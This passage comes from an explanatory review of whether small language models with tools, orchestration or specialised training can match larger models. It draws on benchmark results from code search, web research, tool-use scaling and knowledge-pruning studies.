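The full set of tools beat the placebo for eight of the nine models. For most models, the placebo did about as well as the basic tools, so the gain came from the information the extra tools returned. But the placebo's random results lowered the scores of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4.

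Some of the small models' gain came merely from easier formatting. The extra tools print function names in exactly the form the answer requires, so a model can copy them. Qwen3-4B gave at least one valid location in 44% of its attempts with the basic tools and in 83% with all of them. Checking only whether a model named the right files removes this advantage. On that measure, the extra tools still added 18.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B.

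### A 4-billion-parameter model against a 32-billion one

Bellam did not confirm the claim, often made by people who promote such tools, that the tools let a small, cheap model do a large one's work. Over 1,250 tasks, Qwen3-4B with all the tools scored 4.6 points lower than Qwen3-32B with only the basic ones. To pass the test, the small model had to be reliably no more than 5 points behind, but the margin of error allowed a deficit of up to 6.0.

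The result also depended on how Bellam worded the instructions. On the original 500 tasks, the small model was 7.4 points behind with the main prompt. With two other prompts that asked for the same thing, it was 4.3 and 0.4 points behind, and a researcher who had used only the last one could have reported a tie.

Qwen3-32B still had grep in this comparison, though not the newer tools, and it outscored Qwen3-4B with all the tools. When it had no tools and could see only the problem report, Qwen3-32B scored 16.1%, less than the 21.4% that Qwen3-4B scored with all the tools.

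Qwen3-32B gained less from the extra tools mainly because it was already good at searching. With the basic tools, its searches found all the code it needed in 63% of attempts, compared with 37% for Qwen3-4B and 27% for Qwen3-1.7B.

In an exploratory test planned after reading the main results, Bellam checked how well each model used the right code once it had seen it. Before a model's first turn, Bellam inserted a ten-line search result containing either the functions the model was looking for or irrelevant ones. Compared with the irrelevant functions, the right ones raised accuracy by 6.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.4 for Qwen3-4B and 21.4 for Qwen3-32B. Bellam then adjusted these gains for how often each model would otherwise have missed the code. Although small models have more need of a good search tool, they made less use of the code they were shown, turning it into a correct submission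 at a rate of 0.09 for the 1.7B model and 0.24 for the 4B model, compared with 0.40 for the 32B model.

The pattern also depends on the harness. When models explored the project by typing commands into a shell, Qwen3-32B found the right code without the extra tools less than half as often as in the main harness. Adding the tools raised its score by 10.2 points, close to the 12.8 points they added for Qwen3-4B. The tools looked like a substitute for scale in the main harness, but in the shell they helped the large model nearly as much as the small one. Letting models reason at length before acting roughly halved Qwen3-4B's gain, to 5.2 points.

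Memorised code does not seem to explain the results. On 300 tasks that date from after every model's release, the extra tools raised Qwen3-4B's score by 11.4 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.7. The small model then scored about 30%, against 32.8% for the large one with basic tools, a smaller gap than in the main test.

The embedding search accounted for nearly all the benefit, and for most models the code graph added nothing measurable to it. The embedding search is itself a neural network with 0.6 billion parameters, which complicates the argument that tools contribute decades of conventional software engineering. The study also covers only finding code, not repairing it. When Qwen3-32B tried to write fixes for 100 of the tasks, it succeeded on two, even when given the right files.

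### The same tools and no special training

Bellam's tasks were all of one kind. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the gap between small and large models changes as tasks get longer. They collected 753 search and coding tasks and had three experts time how long each one takes a person. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in the same harness.

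On tasks that take a person six seconds or less, the smallest model succeeded 87% as often as the largest at search and 92% as often at coding. On tasks that take a person between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it succeeded 25% as often at search and 17% as often at coding. Length may not be the only cause, because the long search tasks probably come mostly from harder collections, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Still, testing only quick lookups and short programs would make the small model look like a near replacement for the large one.

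Alazraki and colleagues also built a system that chooses a model for each task. Every model proposes a short plan, and the system picks one by weighing the plan's likely value against its cost. The system beat Qwen3-32B working alone by 3.5 points on search and 2.7 on coding. It still used Qwen3-32B, but reduced costs by giving it about half as much of the work.

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. All had the same eight tools for searching and comparing records in a small made-up database, and none had been trained for the tasks. The best open model overall, a Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, tied with GPT-5.

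| Type of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% |
| Two calls in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources and recovering from conflicts | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long plans under lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

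The tie is partly due to the tasks without tools. All of GPT-5's failures there were on one task, mostly because it paraphrased a passage in technical terms that the automatic checker did not recognise. On the five types of task that need tools, Gemma averages 53.3% and GPT-5 averages 56.7%. Each type has only five tasks, so most of the differences are within the margin of error, but GPT-5's lead on long plans exceeds it.

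Neither model is reliable at long plans, and size only partly explains this. Ministral 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, scored 16% on them, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 4%. On one long task, the 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly did the work correctly but then wrote out its answer without calling the tool that submits it. After an instruction to call that tool was added, it succeeded in all five attempts, up from none in five. The same instruction did not help Gemma or GPT-5, which failed earlier in the task. Some of a small model's failures are therefore easy to fix, though the fix may help only that model.

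A better harness can also help a small model compete. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (January 2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues organised copies of Qwen3-8B into a team. One copy, the orchestrator, planned the work and passed subtasks to other copies that could search the web, run code or read files. These copies reported back in short shared notes. The researchers compared the team with a single Qwen3-32B that used the same tools directly. No model had extra training, and in the main comparison the orchestrator and Qwen3-32B could both reason before acting.

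| Test | Team of Qwen3-8B models | Single Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need several tools) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts) | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team's one clear win was on AIME, where it made no tool calls. Removing its ability to run code raised its score to 60.0%, while removing the shared notes lowered it to 36.7%. The notes, which are a feature of the harness, seem to account for the team's lead of six problems out of 60.

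The GAIA result is better evidence for replacement, because Żywot and colleagues also tried Qwen3-32B as the orchestrator. With 8-billion-parameter models doing the subtasks and reasoning enabled for every model, the system scored 21.2% with the large orchestrator and 24.8% with the small one. The larger model therefore brought no visible benefit when both had the same harness. This test is weak, though, since every system failed about three quarters of the questions and chance could move each score by six points.

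### Small models trained for the job

Specialised training can raise scores far more than these differences in size. *LiteResearcher* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to do web research scored 71.3% on the text-only questions in GAIA, compared with 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model. This result is not directly comparable with the 23% that Qwen3-32B scored without specialised training, because the harness is different and the text-only questions leave out tasks with attached files. But parameter count cannot explain the gap, since the trained model has an eighth as many parameters as Qwen3-32B.

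The most extreme claim of this kind comes from Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*. They trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of requests and worked solutions that use thousands of online services. On ToolBench's own test, the model passed 77.55% of requests, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, with its better search method.

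ChatGPT faced the same requests without any such training. ToolLLaMA had also been trained on ToolBench, but it and ChatGPT both date from 2023. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT scored the solutions by judging whether the text looked adequate, and no solution had to call the services. A model trained on thousands of approved solutions learns how such solutions look, whether or not its calls would work. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's performance with other tools is uncertain because its training data closely matched the test. The experiment shows that a tiny model can learn the format of one benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the model could replace a large one in practice.

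Trained search agents provide more convincing wins, because they have to find real answers on the web. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They made their own training questions as follows:

1. A model with a search engine picks an obscure but well-documented fact as the answer.
2. Other models hide it behind several chains of clues, each too vague to identify the answer by itself.
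3. One checker looks for a second answer that would also fit, and another tries to solve the question from scratch.
4. If a solver gets the answer in only a few searches, the clues go back for rewriting.

The 9-billion-parameter model, trained on recorded searches and then by reinforcement learning, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 52.0% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. Pang and colleagues blocked websites that host the test's answers, because search agents sometimes find those instead of solving the questions. Beating Gemini is real progress for a small model, but other models have overtaken Gemini, and Claude Mythos 5 had already scored 88.0% on the same test.

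Comparisons like this often fail to separate the effects of several differences between systems. *Search-RSI* (2026), which also trains search agents, lists its results beside those of other systems but warns that the systems use different tools, turn limits and, in some cases, graders. It bases its conclusions only on models that share all three.

The effect of training is clearer when the tools and the model's size stay fixed. *ABSeeker* (2026) reports that training raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp score from 37.3% to 55.3%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), training raised a 0.8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across seven question sets from 9.2% to 35.2%, although the model trained on only one of the sets. Both agents already had access to a search engine before this training, but they had to learn how to use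 it.

Large models often help provide that training. The 4-billion-parameter agent in *RE-TRAC* (2026) learned from 104,000 records of searches by GLM-4.7, a much larger model. It scored 30.0% on BrowseComp, beating several other small agents, including the one in *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.5 points. But RE-TRAC's way of organising a search also helped models with 229 to 685 billion parameters, so the method did not benefit only small models.

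Among models with the same training, the larger ones usually do better. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents of several sizes and found that one with 2 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's o3 on some fact-finding tests. Performance still generally rose with size, and small models had more trouble with open-ended research. *LiteResearcher* reports that small agents also make poor use of long contexts, such as those produced by BrowseComp questions, which can require reading more than 20 web pages.

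### When another model supplies the skill

Sometimes a small model does well because a larger one has already done the hard part. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SMITH, a training method that teaches a model to write its own tools. The model sees four solved puzzles of the same type and writes a Python function that should solve any puzzle of that type. It earns a reward if the function works on harder examples. Another model can then use the function from a short description, without seeing the code.

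They trained Qwen3-4B this way on 13 types of puzzle and gave its tools to LFM2.5-350M, which had no training for the tasks. These are the scores on ten types of puzzle that were not part of the training:

| Model solving the puzzles | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | None | 11.6% |
| LFM2.5-350M | Written by Qwen3-4B before training | 23.4% |
| LFM2.5-350M | Written by Qwen3-4B after training | 42.9% |
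| Qwen3-4B before training | None | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Written by itself | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Written by Qwen3-4B after training | 74.5% |

The tools nearly quadrupled the smallest model's score without any change to the model, which only had to pick the right tool and supply the right values. It still scored below Qwen3-4B without tools, and 31.6 points below the 30-billion-parameter model using tools from the same writer. On questions about large tables, the gap was wider, at 4.2% against 38.8%. The tools greatly reduced what a model needed to know about each puzzle, but larger models still used them better.

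The result also partly favours small models, since the 30-billion-parameter model did better with tools written by the 4-billion-parameter model than with its own. The training helped more with writing tools than the extra parameters did.

A small model can borrow skill even more directly by calling large ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Orchestrator-8B, to divide a task among search engines, a code interpreter and other language models, including GPT-5. The training rewarded correct answers, low cost and speed. On the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code. The other scores affect how to interpret this result.

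| Model | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | not given | not given | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |

Ordinary tools raised the untrained small model's score by 1.5 points, access to other models raised it by another 25.9, and training then added 6.5. GPT-5's score fell when it could call other models, because it passed too much work to the weaker GPT-5 mini.

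Orchestrator-8B therefore includes GPT-5 rather than replacing it. When Su and colleagues gave it a different set of models that excluded GPT-5 and that it had not seen in training, it scored 22.0%. However, on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, it called GPT-5 for only about 40% of its steps and still beat GPT-5 working with basic tools. Such a system can reduce how much people use the largest models, but it still depends on someone training them.

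Size matters for the orchestrator as well. *E³-Orch* (2026) compared orchestrators with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger one did better on every test. On GAIA, for example, it scored 20.5%, compared with 15.2% for the smaller one.

### Where small models keep up

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | Small system | Training for the task | Larger system | Did the larger system have the same tools? | Small system's result |
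|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellam | Qwen3-4B | None | Qwen3-32B | No, basic tools only | 4.6 points behind |
| Alazraki and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | None | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Close on short tasks, far behind on long ones |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Gemma 4 26B | None | GPT-5 | Yes | Tied overall, behind on long plans |
| Żywot and colleagues | Team of Qwen3-8B models | None | Qwen3-32B | Yes, in a simpler harness | Ahead on one test, level on one, behind on three |
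| Jhandi and colleagues | OPT-350M | 187,542 examples | ChatGPT | Yes, but no live calls | 51.6 points ahead |
| Pang and colleagues | 9-billion-parameter search agent | Recorded searches and reinforcement learning | Gemini 3 Pro | It could search, but perhaps not in the same harness | 2.4 points ahead |
| Tam and colleagues | LFM2.5-350M | None, but the tools' writer had training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 31.6 points behind |
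| Su and colleagues | Orchestrator-8B | Reinforcement learning | GPT-5 | No, only the small system could call other models | 2.0 points ahead |

Without special training, small models keep up best when a task leaves them few decisions to make. The amount of material matters much less, provided a program can handle it. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models on questions about increasing amounts of code. Models without tools became less accurate as the code grew, while agents with tools often stayed nearly perfect, because the same short script could search a large project as easily as a small one. The paper concludes that a small model may be enough for such tasks if it writes and combines tool calls well. But the small models in the studies by Alazraki and colleagues and Karmakar and Chatterjee fell behind on tasks that required a long series of judgements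 about what to look for next, which a script cannot make.

Small models with tools beat large models on some long tasks, most clearly when the small model has had specialised training or has a larger model among its tools. None of these studies gave a leading model the same specialised training as its small competitor. When researchers trained models of several sizes in the same way, as in *QUEST* and *E³-Orch*, the larger ones generally did better, although even these were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

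## Does using tools well itself require a large model?

Small models with tools kept up with larger ones on short tasks but fell behind on tasks that required many judgements in a row. Even a single use of a tool involves several judgements. Suppose someone asks a model whether £1,900 a month is a high rent for a two-bedroom flat in a certain part of town. A good answer takes five steps:

1. The model notices that it needs help, because any figure it remembers will be out of date.
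2. It chooses a tool, such as a database of current listings rather than a general web search.
3. It writes the call, with the right area and number of bedrooms in the format that the database accepts.
4. It judges the result. If the database returns an average of £450, the figure is probably a weekly rent.
5. It combines the result with the rest of the task, by converting the average to about £1,950 a month and comparing the two rents.

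### When examples in the prompt were not enough

In 2023 and early 2024, a popular way to give a model a tool was to put a few examples of its use in the prompt, without further training. *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reported on more than 340 experiments with this method at Google, covering three models, including GPT-3, and four sets of questions. In almost every setting, models with tools did no better than the same models without them. Tools did not help even with obscure people and places or difficult calculations, where they should have been most useful. Some methods also used up to ten times as many tokens as answering without a tool.

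This is partly because the comparison was stricter than usual. In some experiments, the model without a tool followed the same procedure but wrote the tool's replies itself. Breaking a question into parts can help even when the model looks nothing up, so in a weaker comparison that benefit would have looked like an effect of the tool. Jacovi thought that training models to use tools was more promising than prompting them, and such training has since become routine.

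### The same training at different sizes

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, measured how much training improves tool use in models of different sizes. The Apple team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 64 imitation apps, such as shops and messaging services, with 10,472 functions that a model could call. Gemini also wrote 458,752 tasks, each with a program to check whether a model had completed it. The team then trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to imitate successful attempts at the tasks by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. They trained 849 models in total, on different selections of tasks.

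The models start without a list of functions, so they have to find out which apps exist, what each one can do and how to call it. Success therefore depends on most of the five steps at once. The table shows the share of test tasks that models completed before and after training on the full set. None of the test tasks used apps from the training tasks.

| Test | 4B parameters | 9B | 27B | Lead of 27B over 4B, in points |
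|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% | 46.8 → 15.1 |
| BFCL, several requests in a row | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% | 27.1 → 13.9 |
| ASTRA-Bench, personal assistance | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% | 22.8 → 8.1 |
| New apps from the same generator | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% | 19.7 → 16.8 |

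Much of the large model's initial lead came from things that a small model could learn. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 27-billion-parameter one on AppWorld and on the new apps, but not on the other two tests. More training narrowed the gap further on AppWorld, where the large model led by 29.1 points after training on a well-chosen set of 32,768 tasks and by about half that after training on all the tasks. On the other three tests, its lead was slightly larger after the full training. With equal training, the larger model did better on every test.

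The 2-billion-parameter model did so much worse that Szot and colleagues left it out of this comparison. The formula they fitted to their results suggests that more data of the same kind would not rescue it:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν.

A is the number of apps, T the number of tasks per app, S the number of starting databases per task, and D the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The function σ ranges from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each model size. A score of 0 is the model's result before training, and 1 is the best result of any model in the study. As T grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the first factor sets a ceiling on the score. With 64 apps and S and D both at 4, their highest settings, the fitted ceiling is about 0.34 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.87 for 4 billion, 0.89 for 9 billion and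 0.98 for 27 billion.

For this kind of work, the minimum useful size seems to be between 2 and 4 billion parameters, at least in the Qwen3.5 family. Smaller models can use simpler tools. One with 0.8 billion parameters has learned to use a search engine fairly well.

The kind of training matters too. When Szot and colleagues also trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models on an existing collection of simpler tool conversations, the models' scores fell in five of eight comparisons. Drawing tasks from eight apps worked best when there were only a few hundred tasks, but with 4,096 or more, using all 64 apps worked best. A small model therefore needs a lot of varied training to approach a large one, and in this study that training consisted of copying a stronger model.

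### Looking for a tool

Success rates for whole tasks do not show which of the five steps a model gets wrong. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a game to try to isolate the decision to look for a tool.

In the game, a model has to open about ten locked doors with a limited number of actions. Examining a door yields a random key and a random shard. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, which the researchers call grinding. It can also discover that two particular kinds of shard combine into a machine that produces any key on demand. With ten doors, grinding takes 39 actions on average and the limit is 47, so it usually works but can run out of actions.

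They split the chance of success as follows:

S = C × R × E + G.

Curiosity (C) is the chance that the model collects the right shards. Recognition (R) is the chance that it then builds the machine, and efficiency (E) is the chance that it wins after building it. G is the chance that it wins without the machine. In both the Claude and Qwen3.5 families, success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, but recognition fell. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

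A follow-up test suggests why. Qwen models had to do long division and had 4 to 20 tools available, all with meaningless names. One tool returned the answer, and the rest returned "no result". One version of the prompt mentioned only that the tools existed, and the other added that exactly one could solve the problem. The table shows how often Qwen3.5 models found the right tool.

| Parameters | Without the hint | With the hint |
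|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 29% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 28% |
| 9 billion | 5% | 24% |
| 27 billion | 2% | 60% |

Without the hint, larger models mostly did the division themselves. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 157 of 180 problems without tools, compared with 35 for the smallest model. It rarely needed the unlabelled tools, so its low recognition was reasonable and did not reflect a lack of ability. With the hint, it tried an average of 5.6 tools per problem, up from 0.2.

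Only the mid-sized models chose badly. Even with the hint, the 9-billion-parameter model called no tool on 80 of 180 problems, and it solved fewer problems overall than it would have by searching. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. In their account, the smallest models have no other way to get an answer, the largest try a tool as an extra chance that takes little effort, and those in between attempt calculations they cannot reliably finish. They base this on transcripts and counts of tool calls, and did not manipulate the models' confidence directly.

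Size does not guarantee good judgement here either. Qwen3-32B, from an older family, solved none of the problems by hand but found the right tool only 6% of the time. With the one-sentence hint in its prompt, it found the tool 85% of the time, which suggests that the decision to look for a tool depends heavily on instructions and habits. Real tools also come with descriptions, so a model rarely has to guess which of 20 tools might work.

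### Calling a tool when needed and using the result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests what models do with tools whose purpose is clear. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool, which returns a value different from the one the model probably remembers. The other 250 need no tool, though the same tools are available. Four of the 19 models tested form two pairs that differ mainly in size.

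| Model | Called the tool and used the result | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0% |

The last column covers the 250 tasks that need no tool, and the others cover the 750 that do. In a small share of those 750, the model used the tool but added invented details.

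Larger models were clearly better at using tool results. In both the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model ignored results less than half as often as the smaller one. Size made little consistent difference to whether models called a tool when they needed one. The larger Llama missed slightly more of these calls than the smaller one, and Qwen2.5-72B missed more than Qwen2.5-32B, which missed 12.1%.

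Whether a model makes needless tool calls seems to depend on its training. Llama-3.1-70B called tools on 77.7% of the tasks that needed none, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, never did. Neither did a Qwen model with a tenth of the parameters. Soni did not retrain any model to confirm the cause, but parameter count cannot explain such a large difference between models of similar size.

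This test always counts the tool's result as correct, so a model scores best by accepting it. A model that remembered the true share price and rejected the tool's altered one would lose points. The test therefore measures whether a model uses a result, but not whether it can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Asking for help and using it

A model that is stuck has to work out what it is missing before it can ask for it. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) first checked whether small models fail because they do not notice their own uncertainty. They studied eight models with roughly 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Even the small models often expressed doubt, with words such as "wait" and "hmm", but the larger ones were more likely to then correct the mistake.

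The researchers then took unfinished solutions that a model had tried and failed to complete eight times, and added either a prompt to reconsider, a relevant hint that did not give the answer, or a hint meant for another problem. The relevant hint helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and the unrelated hint helped very little. So the models often lacked information that more thinking would not supply.

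On the same problems, larger models generally gained more from a relevant hint. In the bug-finding study, Bellam similarly found that a larger model was much more likely to answer correctly once it had the right code. Small models therefore need help more often but benefit less from it, which counts against the idea that tools simply make up for what a small model lacks.

Lee and colleagues next tried to fix this weakness through training. Their system, FlyBy, lets a small model query three larger DeepSeek models, which receive only the question it writes and not the original problem. The small model first learned from examples in which one such question had turned a failed solution into a correct one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers, minus a penalty for the cost of reaching them. The table shows how many of 1,158 hard problems each system solved at least once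 in eight attempts.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B able to ask questions, without training | 24.4% |
| FlyBy-4B (Qwen3-4B after training) | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 41.6% |
| FlyBy-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 56.9% |

Access to the larger models added 3.2 points, and training added another 21.6. FlyBy-4B also learned to ask them questions at sensible moments. In a separate test, asking a question raised its chance of success by 5.3 points on average, while reasoning further from the same point brought essentially no improvement.

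The comparison with Qwen3-14B favors the small model, because Qwen3-14B could not consult other models. The researchers had also chosen problems that Qwen3-4B usually failed, which makes its starting score look low. The knowledge still came from large models, so the result supports using a small model to direct the work, but not doing without large models. FlyBy-8B scored higher after the same kind of training, which shows that size still helped.

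### Evidence that reasoning and knowledge come apart

Even if small models can learn to use tools, the cognitive core depends on whether a model can lose most of its stored facts and still reason. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this by pruning four trained models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, which means setting their least useful weights to zero. They recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

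| Task | Share of weights they could remove |
|---|---|
| Answering TriviaQA questions from memory | 30% |
| Answering WebQuestions from memory | 40% |
| Answering TriviaQA questions with a supporting text | 50% |
| Answering Natural Questions with a supporting text | 60% |
| Following a text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Working out a rule from 32 numerical examples | 60–70% |

Models trained separately at different sizes followed the same pattern. A 13-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse at recall than a 30-billion-parameter one, but given a supporting text, a 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues guessed that storing facts takes parameters in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small, general-purpose mechanism may handle information in the context. Houliston and colleagues later proved the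 claim about storing facts for their setting.

Removing 70% of the weights makes a model about three times smaller, but Karpathy's cognitive core would be about a thousand times smaller than the leading models. The tasks were also simple. Copying an answer from a passage takes much less skill than working a hint into a half-finished proof, which may be why the pruned models performed so well while the small models that Lee and colleagues tested did not.

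Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorised material more selectively. Their method measures how much a model's average error rises when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. The average rises steeply if many texts rely on that direction, but hardly changes if only one memorised passage does, even though the shift badly damages the model's recall of that passage. The team removed the directions that hardly affected the average from three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the resulting model.

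| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

For supporters of the cognitive core, this result is close to ideal, because the model mainly lost what a calculator and a search engine can supply. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as before, ending with 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts fell most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

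The result also bears on Goedecke's worry that a model that loses the cases behind a technique may lose the technique too. In this experiment, the technique mostly survived. But the model had learned to reason before the edit removed the facts, and it may have needed them to do so. The edit also did not make the network smaller.

*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, less than 0.3% of the amount used for Llama 3. The model did well on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and had some success on the broader MMLU exam. *HRM-Text* presents these results as a partial separation of reasoning from factual knowledge. However, the training data was arranged as tasks, and mathematics problems usually contain all the facts needed to solve them, so the results are weaker evidence about work that requires the model to combine facts from outside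 sources.

*Evolve* (2026) tests a 2-billion-parameter model on 250 specialist questions, some of which require combining several facts. The model answered 33% correctly alone and 85% with an outside store of notes that a larger teacher model had written for it. The paper does not test a larger model with the same notes, so it is unclear how much reasoning ability the small model still lacked.

### Why small models miss rare skills

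The strongest recent argument for size concerns what a model can learn from a mixture of tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) began with a simple mathematical model of a network with room for a fixed number of features. A feature's utility is how often its task appears in training multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. They proved that the best network of a given size keeps the features with the highest utility.

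Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%. Within each task, the usefulness of successive features falls in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for only four features uses all of them for the common task and never learns the rare one, however much data it sees, while a network with room for five also learns the rare task's most useful feature.

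During training, a small network adjusts to a rare example, but training on common tasks overwrites the change before the next rare example appears. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well enough that further training on them changes it only slightly, so it retains what it learned from the rare example.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two invented puzzles to ordinary training text at different frequencies. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order for 100 tokens and say which of two came first. Only the larger models learned the rarer puzzles, and they could also solve pairs that were not in the training data, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples. Models also learned less from 100 examples once every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the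 same.

Many skills that make tool use valuable, such as spotting that a family dispute depends on a point of tax law, are probably rare in ordinary text. This theory predicts that a small model trained on the same text would fail to learn many of them.

But the same theory implies that a small network could have learned the rare task if the data had contained more of it. If each task in the example made up half of the training data, their best features would have equal utility, and a network with room for two features would learn both. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a skill more frequent in the data may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. Removing trivia from the training data, as Karpathy proposes, would make everything that remains more frequent. The gains that Szot and colleagues got from concentrated practice also fit this account.

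But someone has to know which skills to add. A general-purpose model gets requests that nobody anticipated, and a large model may have learned the necessary skill from a few pages of training data that nobody would have thought to select. Training does carry over to some extent, since the Apple team's models got better at AppWorld tasks that combine several apps even though all their training tasks used a single app. But combining apps is a fairly small step from using one, and it is not clear how far such transfer goes.

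### How much knowledge a tool user needs

Even a model with excellent general reasoning needs some knowledge to use a search engine. Writing a useful query, noticing a false result and seeing connections between subjects each require a different amount of knowledge.

Writing a query seems to be largely a skill that a small model can learn. The models that helped FlyBy-4B saw only its questions, so it had to work out what it was missing and describe it. In a simpler version, the untrained small model asked for help once, before it started reasoning, and solved 34.1% of the problems instead of 46.0%. The gap was larger on harder problems. Working on a problem first makes it clearer what to ask.

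A model often needs only rough knowledge to catch a false result. If it knows that France has tens of millions of people, it can reject a population of 6.8 million without remembering the exact figure. Picking the right order of magnitude out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, while picking an exact number out of ten billion takes about 33. A small model could therefore store rough figures on many subjects in about a tenth of the space that exact ones would need. It would still miss an error of a few per cent, but so would most large models, and either could check a second source.

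Stored knowledge can also make a model worse at using what it reads. Soni found that models ignored correct tool results most often in finance, at a median rate of 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity, possibly because they had memorised plausible share prices that competed with the tool's. In the study by Jin and colleagues, pruning made one model 9.7% more accurate at following texts that contradicted what it had learned. Both findings support Karpathy's suspicion that memorised facts can do harm, but in both tests the model was supposed to believe whatever it read, and the same facts would help protect it when a source is wrong.

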